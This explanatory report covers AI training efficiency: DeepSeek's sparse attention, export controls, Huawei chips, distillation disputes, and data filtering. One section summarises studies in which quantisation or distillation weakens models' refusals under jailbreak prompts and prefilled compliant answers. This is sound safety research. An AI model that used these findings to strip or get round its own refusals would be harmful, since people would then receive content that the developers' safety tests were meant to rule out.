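Compression shrinks the cache, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore quadruples the total work of attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of this work, called sparse attention. A small component, the indexer, first gives each earlier token a relevance score:

score = sum over the indexer's heads of weight × max(0, query · key)

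The query and weight come from the new token, and the key comes from the earlier one. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to a model it had already trained. It first trained the indexer alone to match the full model's attention, using 2.1 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor overall and scored four points higher on an outside long-document test.

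However, the indexer still examines every earlier token. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which builds on DeepSeek's method, points out that for long enough texts the indexer requires more computation than the attention step itself. Some layers in V4 merge neighbouring tokens into single entries before the indexer scores them. Others merge much larger groups and apply full attention to the merged entries. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

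### Did scarcity cause these designs?

The best evidence that export controls shaped DeepSeek's work is in how it linked its chips. Zhao and colleagues present DualPipe and the four-machine limit as responses to the H800's restrictions. They also write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000. The four-machine limit may have had little lasting value, however, because DeepSeek removed it in V4 and a lab with unrestricted chips would have needed it less.

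Any lab would want the other designs. Mixture-of-experts models and methods for shrinking the cache existed before the export controls, and Nvidia's own software already supported 8-bit training. Money was also scarce. Zhao and colleagues say the cost of huge clusters is a barrier for smaller companies, and DeepSeek would have faced that barrier even without the controls.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American research organisation, gives three replies to the claim that controls backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient:

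- All labs pursue efficiency, including those with the most chips. American developers had already released small, cheap models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- Scarcity may encourage efficient methods, but it also leaves less compute for finding them and scaling them up. If having less compute led to better ideas, small startups would lead the field.
- The controls had barely taken effect. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before they began, and the United States did not ban H800 exports until October 2023.

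The startup comparison is weak, because startups also have less money and fewer researchers, and a lab can be inventive about efficiency without leading the field. RAND's last point is stronger, but if DeepSeek built V3 with chips that the controls had hardly affected, V3 is not evidence for or against the idea that controls lead to efficiency.

DeepSeek's own statements support RAND's point about experiments. Zhao and colleagues explain that testing each technique at full scale would have cost too much, so they tested on small models, made a few adjustments at large scale, and combined everything in a single run. In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek attributes its model's narrower knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" and plans to use more compute. The report also says that the gap between open and proprietary models appeared to be widening.

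Liang seems to have been blunter with investors in May 2026. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July, and the Chinese business site Huxiu published it with a warning that it was machine-transcribed and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series Nvidia chips, an order of magnitude fewer than the American leaders. He attributed China's talent shortage to its compute shortage, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* also reports that he called computing power the company's biggest constraint.

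He had a reason to stress this, since he was raising money to buy chips. But his claim fits the technical reports, and DeepSeek probably wouldn't want more compute so badly if having less were an advantage. Scarcity probably influenced which problems its researchers chose, while making it harder for them to test solutions.

A shortage of training compute can also make a model more expensive to run. An experimental version of V3.2 matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on Codeforces programming problems, but it generated about 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek shortened the standard V3.2's answers to save money and accepted lower scores.

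### Moving to Huawei chips

DeepSeek has also adapted its models to Chinese chips, mostly for inference. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that an experimental version of V3.2 could run on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release. In April 2026, Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

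"Training" here could mean any of several stages. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) found no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Later stages are easier to move to Huawei chips because in reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating answers, much as they do when serving customers.

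Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham considers this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, which often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. For large training runs, which depend more on arithmetic speed, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. By that estimate, 16,000 Ascends are equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

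Huawei's limited chip output initially restricted the supply of V4. DeepSeek warned that it could serve only limited traffic until new Ascend 950 chips arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. V4-Pro already cost only $3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $30. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut its price further once Huawei made more chips.

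By December 2026, Ascend 950 chips were handling large-scale traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. In DeepSeek's live figures, published by the Chinese technology site ITHome, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens.

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes how DeepSeek compensated for the Ascend 950DT being weaker than Nvidia's GB200. The chip has 17% of the GB200's 8-bit arithmetic speed, but half its memory speed. DeepSeek raised output from about 2,500 to 6,800 tokens a second per chip by spreading V4.1-Flash's experts over 64 chips instead of 32 and improving the software. The higher figure is about 30% of a GB200's output at the same responsiveness, and the Ascend reads prompts about a third as fast.

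Careful design made up for some of the hardware's limits in inference. Using Ascend chips to handle requests can also free Nvidia chips for research. Pre-training is harder to move to Chinese chips, though not impossible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as V4-Pro's pre-training. LongCat performs worse than the leading models.

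### Could controls speed up the frontier?

Even if export controls slow DeepSeek, they could speed up development of the world's most capable systems. In *Archimedes's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, Archimedes (2025) argues that Chinese labs with few chips put more of their effort into efficiency and then publish what they find. American labs can adopt these methods, in effect delegating part of their research to China, and spend their own effort on experiments and scaling.

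Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, perhaps the most important. He thought a change in research focus was unlikely to make up for losing that compute. Archimedes accepted that controls slow progress in China, but said their effect on global progress was harder to determine. If Chinese labs only repeated Western work, slowing them down would not slow the frontier. The frontier might advance faster if scarcity pushed them towards problems that Western labs neglected. Archimedes conceded that the loss of research probably outweighs this benefit.

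Greenblatt's estimates help show how large the change in focus would have to be. He guessed that AI companies would value a doubling of compute about as much as making their staff 1.6 times as fast, or perhaps only 1.35 times. He also thought well-enforced controls might cut Chinese companies' compute by a factor of three. If the same trade-off holds for larger changes, that cut would hurt a company about as much as slowing its staff by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

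Suppose that a fifth of a well-equipped Chinese lab's discoveries would be new and useful to American labs. If controls slow its research by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, that share must rise to between 32% and 42% for American labs to receive as many new ideas as they would without the controls. The share would have to rise further to speed up the frontier. That is possible, but it would be a large shift for labs that mostly work on the same problems as everyone else.

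It is also hard to tell how much American labs have learned from DeepSeek. RAND notes that these labs could use DeepSeek's methods to train stronger models, but may have discovered similar methods earlier and kept them secret. LongCat, from another Chinese lab, uses sparse attention that builds on DeepSeek's work. In the other direction, DeepSeek's V4 report credits OpenAI, among others, for one of the model's attention techniques.

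The argument also depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish, which export controls do not force them to do. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* portrays Liang as driven more by a personal belief in pursuing machine intelligence than by commercial trends. If he would publish without the controls, a DeepSeek with more chips might produce even more that frontier labs could use.

### How far open-weight models trail

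DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. The Institute for Progress's October estimate for Chinese models was six and a half months. Using the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a gap of almost ten months for V3 in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. By then the best open model on that index was Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

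Public benchmarks may overstate how good open models are, since developers can train towards tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The other analysis found its widest gap only a month earlier, so a single release can change the measured gap.

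These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any stronger ones that frontier labs keep for themselves. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, would also narrow the gap, so a narrow gap doesn't have to come from efficient design.

DeepSeek's own estimates of how far it trails the frontier differ widely. The V4 report puts the model's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind. But Liang told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind and had about a twentieth of the compute of the leading American companies, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*.

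The choice between these estimates matters for the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example. A lab with a twentieth of the compute and equally efficient methods would then be about 14 months behind, which falls within Liang's range. On his estimate, DeepSeek is roughly as efficient as the American leaders. If it is only 3 to 6 months behind, it must be about 6 to 11 times as efficient, counting anything it gained from distillation. (Both figures are rough, because the twentyfold gap covers all of a company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.)

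## DeepSeek-R1's small models and the 2026 dispute over distillation

Distillation may explain part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency. It means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A lab with few chips can use it to copy some abilities that took another lab far more compute to develop. DeepSeek published a well-known experiment that used its own R1 model as the teacher. American security agencies also accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

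### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly it spreads them:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens)

Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and considers only three words:

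| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| banana | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

An ordinary training text contains only "Canberra", so a student trained on it learns nothing about "Sydney" or "banana". A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can also learn that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "banana". At a temperature of 1, though, both wrong answers have such low probabilities that they barely affect training. At a temperature of 4, they have about half the total probability between them, so the student has to learn how they compare.

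Hinton and colleagues introduced this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They ran the teacher and student at the same high temperature during distillation, then set the student's back to 1. But in the Apple-led study *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best language-model students by distilling at a temperature of 1.

Commercial AI services rarely reveal all of these probabilities, so outsiders usually train on the text the teacher writes. This text contains only the words the teacher chose, but it can include a whole chain of reasoning. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a typical 2024 project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, expanded them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used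 them to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method suits developers short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. DeepSeek then used R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning.

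For comparison, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
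| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation beat direct reinforcement learning on every test, and the 32B student came fairly close to its teacher in maths. Even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o in maths, though not in science or programming.

Small models seem to gain less from reinforcement learning because they have fewer good strategies to discover and reward. In DeepSeek's early tests, a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model produced longer answers but began to repeat themselves, and their maths scores hardly improved. A 7B model specialised for maths did better, scoring 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, while the standard version scored 7.9%.

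The 32B student needs a twentieth of R1's memory but nearly as much arithmetic per token, because R1, like V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on each token. The 7B student needs only about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token, and it scored 55.5% on AIME.

### When distillation saves compute

DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1. Busbridge and colleagues studied how much the teacher's cost matters, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. In a simplified form, their formula for the total compute is:

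total = 6 × student size × student tokens (training the student)
+ 2 × teacher size × student tokens (running the teacher)
+ 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens (training the teacher)

Suppose a lab distils a 10-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 200 billion tokens, into a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10^21 operations, running the teacher takes 2 × 10^21, and training the teacher takes 12 × 10^21. The whole project takes about 24 times as much compute as training the student alone. A lab that wanted only the small model could instead use that compute to train it directly on about 24 times as much data.

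Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the lab already has a teacher model or will also use the one it trains for something else. The student's training budget must also stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always matches distillation given enough data or compute. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it.

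These results come from students trained to match a teacher's probabilities during pre-training, so the exact thresholds may not apply to students that learn from written reasoning. But the point about the teacher's cost should hold for both kinds of student. A lab that queries a rival's model is using a teacher that the rival paid to train. The lab with the best model has no better teacher to copy, so it has to pay the full cost of developing any new ability.

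### Quantisation, pruning and memory

Developers can also shrink a model after training it. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes a common format that divides the parameters into groups of 64 and rounds each one to the nearest of 16 values. If the parameters in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the 16 values are 0.05 apart, and a parameter of 0.12 becomes 0.10. (V3's 8-bit training also scaled numbers in small groups, but it used the lower precision from the start.)

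Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to the output. A developer can set individual parameters to zero, but this saves time only if the chip can skip the zeros. Removing whole layers or attention heads saves time on any chip but usually does more damage. Developers therefore often train the pruned model further, with the original as its teacher.

Compression matters most when a model doesn't fit in memory. A 16-bit number takes two bytes and a 4-bit number takes half a byte, so for a model with a trillion parameters:

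at 16 bits: 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 TB
at 4 bits: 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 TB
memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200s: 8 × 141 GB ≈ 1.13 TB

The 16-bit model needs at least two servers, while the 4-bit model fits on one and leaves more than half the memory for users' conversations. One server could hold at most about 560 billion parameters at 16 bits, or about 2.3 trillion at 4 bits. A developer that wants its model to run on one server therefore has to size it to fit. It can spread a larger model over several servers, but the links between servers are much slower than those inside one.

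### Effects on refusals

Developers usually test the original model for safety, but many people run a smaller copy. If quantisation or distillation weakens the model's refusals, the original's test results will overstate how safe the copy is.

Standard quality tests may not reveal when quantization makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of number format and model, with six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than three percentage points in all six models.

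Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit copies:

- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts (prompts that disguise a harmful request) before quantisation and 34.8% after. It had not become better at spotting harm, because it also refused more harmless requests in the same style.
- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for it. It continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time instead of 18.0%.
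- Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors of the two affected models with random errors of the same size. The random errors had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the original errors reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore depends on how a format rounds each parameter, not only on how many bits it uses. This may explain why earlier audits disagreed. In 2025, for example, Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantised models and found that no method was consistently the safest.

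Distillation can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small ones using ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against each small model, on the test where that model worsened most. "Chat format" means that the training data included the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's.

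| Student (test) | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Ordinary training, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B (HarmBench) | 12 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Gemma 2B (SORRY-Bench) | 16 | 51 | 19 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B (HarmBench) | 18 | 31 | 18 | 32 |

Gemma and Qwen declined about as much after ordinary training on the same data, without a teacher, as after distillation. The further training therefore probably caused their decline, and distillation added little. Llama declined considerably more with a teacher than without one.

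Training on a safe teacher's refusals doesn't reliably make students safer either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as a teacher to protect students from jailbreaks, but this made them less safe. The paper suggests that the students may have magnified the teacher's failures, which occurred in 3.1% of attempts. But distillation can also improve safety. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, passed on safety behaviour without making the students refuse too often.

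Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may lose less. Still, refusals matter more in copies that people run themselves, because they often lack a commercial service's filters. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, 85.9% of answers were unsafe without the company's filter and 4.3% with it.

### The accusations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also said the Chinese government probably knew. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports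 that the agencies' advisory lists which American models each company used and for what, such as solving maths problems or reviewing code.

American AI companies had made similar complaints earlier in the year. Anthropic said three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The agencies described a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that helped Chinese companies get round American restrictions.

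China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and its foreign ministry credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no firm commitments.

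Distillation is a standard technique, so the dispute is mainly about permission. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some legal specialists doubt that distilling a closed model counts as theft, because a model's outputs are unlikely to qualify as intellectual property. But American companies ban Chinese firms from using their models, and some also forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. A Chinese company could therefore break a contract without legally committing theft. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in July against sweeping restrictions on techniques like distillation.

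### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. In testimony to a House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood similarly argued that distillation lets Chinese companies create near-frontier models without costly innovation. Some American researchers, including the OpenAI executive Dean Ball, disagree. They think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because his company has accused Chinese firms of distilling its models.

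The published figures show how much the companies allegedly took, but not how much it helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* makes the same point about the agencies' and Anthropic's disclosures.

If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. That is far too little to replace pre-training. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to turn Qwen and Llama into capable reasoning models. "Critical core" therefore seems too strong a description of distillation's role in a company's model development as a whole, though it could be fair for the later stages of training.

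Some distillation also happens by accident. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A developer could learn from American models without querying one, so distillation's total contribution is even harder to measure.

Distillation weakens the effect of chip limits, since a lab can buy a stronger model's answers when it can't buy the chips to produce them itself. But it doesn't remove the need for compute, because the student model still has to be good enough to learn from the teacher, and that depends on compute-intensive pre-training.

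### Can distillation advance the frontier?

When a lab copies a rival's better model, distillation mainly spreads existing abilities. R1's students all scored below R1 on these tests, and DeepSeek concluded that further advances may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Busbridge and colleagues found some students that outperformed their teachers, but ordinary training would have done at least as well with enough data.

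Copying could even slow the frontier, if cheap imitations reduce the income that leading labs use to pay for their next models.

Frontier labs gain more directly when they distil their own models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate hearing that major AI companies do this routinely. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Serving customers with a model that needs less compute can leave more chips for research.

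Suppose a lab splits its compute equally between serving customers and research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and distillation halves the compute needed for serving. That frees a quarter of the lab's compute. If all of it goes to research, researchers have 50% more than before, about what they would gain in three and a half months if their compute grew fourfold a year. But this is a one-time gain, and lower prices may attract enough new customers to use up the freed compute.

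A lab can also make its own model a better teacher by giving it more time to answer. When R1 answered each AIME problem many times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 79.8% to 86.7%. A lab can train a model on its best answers so that it learns to produce them on the first attempt, then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepSeek did something similar while developing R1, when it trained the next version on good answers selected from an intermediate one. The AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1% at that stage, although DeepSeek also added other new data.

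This kind of distillation can advance frontier AI, but the new ability comes from generating and checking many answers, which takes a lot of compute. A lab with plenty of chips can generate and check more answers, so a chip shortage would slow this kind of progress too.

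## DataComp-LM: choosing training data under a fixed compute budget

A lab can also save compute by training on better text. A stronger model's outputs are one source of such text, but most pre-training text still comes from the web, which is full of spam, navigation menus and near-identical pages. Developers often can't tell how much a new dataset helped, because they change the model and the training method at the same time.

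*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark in which only the training data varies. Its full pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose one of five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They receive a random sample of the pool, from 469 billion tokens at the smallest scale to 15.7 trillion at the largest. They then decide what to keep and train a model on it. Everyone at the same scale uses the same model design, training settings and compute, so differences in score come from the data, apart from random variation between runs.

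### From web pages to training text

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments and used the results to build their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, in four steps:

1. A program extracts the main text from each page's HTML code. This matters more than it might seem. A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 24.1 with this text and 20.7 with the text that Common Crawl extracts itself.
2. Simple rules from an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, remove pages that are not in English, repeat themselves too much or look like spam.
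3. Deduplication removes near-copies. The software keeps a compact record of text it has already seen, called a Bloom filter, which makes this practical for very large collections.
4. A classifier scores the remaining documents, and the top 10% go into the dataset.

These steps leave 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool.

The classifier is a simple program called fastText that looks at words and pairs of words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text. The choice of good examples made a large difference. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the text the classifier selected scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. In a test with smaller models, fastText also beat a method that used a language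 model to judge whether each document was useful.

### How much compute it saved

The table compares 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 138 billion tokens. Core is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25.

| Dataset | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 37.1 | 25.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 26.3 |
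| RefinedWeb | 39.7 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.8 | 42.2 |

A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline also scored 37.1 on Core. It matched the larger C4 model with a sixth of the compute.

Li and colleagues then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7 on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 with 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison is less informative because the models differ in more than their web text. Li and colleagues added code and maths data, and Meta has not released Llama's training data. Meta also trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens. Extra tokens bring small gains at that scale, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

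Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) give a better estimate in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They trained over 500 models on differently filtered data and calculated how much compute it took to reach the same score with each filter. Their own filter, BETR, favours documents that resemble benchmark questions. Applied to text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.7 compared with no further filtering, and by 1.8 compared with DCLM-Baseline. The DCLM classifier alone therefore cut compute by a factor of about 2.6, which is within the threefold limit that a study from MIT gives for data selection. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2.6 equals about seven months of growth.

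Some of this gain comes from choosing data that suits the tests. BETR scored 44.2 on tests it had not targeted, while DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. DCLM-Baseline may have a milder version of the same problem, since its designers also used benchmark results to choose their classifier.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves less text to train on. A lab with little compute may never use all of it, but a lab with more compute has to repeat it, and a model learns less from each repetition.

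Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this effect in models that match images to captions. They described a model's error after n training examples as:

error = a × n^b + d

Here b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls. They assumed that b shrinks towards zero as the model sees the same data again:

b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k ÷ τ)

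The half-life, τ, is the number of repetitions after which b has halved. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth of the data was less useful than fresh examples from the third-best tenth. With a pool of 128 million examples, keeping the top 10% worked best for training runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. In runs of over 450 million, using the whole pool beat a popular filter that kept about 10%.

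A simplified example shows why. Suppose a lab has 1 trillion tokens of good text and 3 trillion of ordinary text. A good token is worth 1 point on first reading and an ordinary token 0.4, and each rereading is worth 60% of the one before. The table gives the total value, in trillions of points:

| Tokens the lab can afford to train on | Good text only, repeated | All the text, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
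| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 trillion | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 4 trillion | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| 8 trillion | 2.46 | 3.52 |

The strict filter is much better at small compute budgets but worse once the budget covers training on 4 trillion tokens. A lab can do even better by training on the good text twice and then moving to the ordinary text, because a third pass over the good text would be worth only 0.36 points per token. With 4 trillion tokens, this plan is worth 2.40.

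Language models usually repeat their data much less than image models do, so one might expect this to matter less for them. But Mizrahi and colleagues found that larger budgets favoured looser filters even when models read nothing twice. The best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP and the top 30% at 10^23. They suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text. Their formula for the best percentage to keep is:

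percentage kept = 4 × 10^−5 × (training FLOP)^0.25

This reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than a current frontier run. But the formula may well fail so far beyond the experiments it was based on. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear link between compute and the best filter, and suggests that Mizrahi and colleagues extrapolated too far.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether a lab with enough compute should filter its training data at all. On samples of Common Crawl with 670 million to 10 billion tokens, sufficiently large models eventually did better on raw text than on filtered text. Some even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times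 their figure for current frontier runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, frontier runs would reach that level in nearly five years.

These two thresholds differ partly because they concern different filters. Mizrahi and colleagues started with text that had already been through basic cleaning, while Mohri and colleagues asked when basic cleaning stops helping. A frontier lab might reasonably loosen its quality classifier years before it stops removing spam.

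### Making more text

A lab that runs out of good text can use a model to rewrite what it has. In the two-pool example, rewriting the good text would help if each new token were worth more than 0.4 points, ignoring the compute needed to produce it.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, rewrote web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal parts rewritten and original text. The best model, which used tables, averaged 17.2 on their tests, compared with 13.8 for DCLM-Baseline. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters generally worked about as well as one with 27 billion. But models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those also trained on ordinary web pages, mostly because they were weaker at common-sense understanding.

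Results for fully synthetic datasets conflict. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, about 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In its tests, a model trained on SYNTH beat models trained on web documents or Wikipedia by 11 to 17 points with about the same compute. But when Niklaus and colleagues compared existing datasets, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM-Baseline. SYNTH consists largely of questions, answers and written reasoning, so it may do best on tests in that style.

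Synthetic text mainly helps with a shortage of data, which affects labs with plenty of compute first. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, equivalent to nearly nine passes through DCLM-Baseline. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found that returns diminish after about four passes. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that data is replacing compute as the limit on frontier pre-training. With its method, SynPro, a limited set of real text was worth 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as with simple repetition. A lab that lost half its chips would need less text and so have less use for such methods.

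### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers choose problems instead of documents. The model typically tries each problem several times and learns from the difference between its good and bad answers. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, it learns almost nothing. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is:

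1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

That is 99% when p is one half, but only 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.01. Very easy and very hard problems therefore waste most of the compute spent on them. Difficulty also changes during training, so the developers of ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model, filtered their problems again between stages to remove those that had become too easy (*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, 2026).

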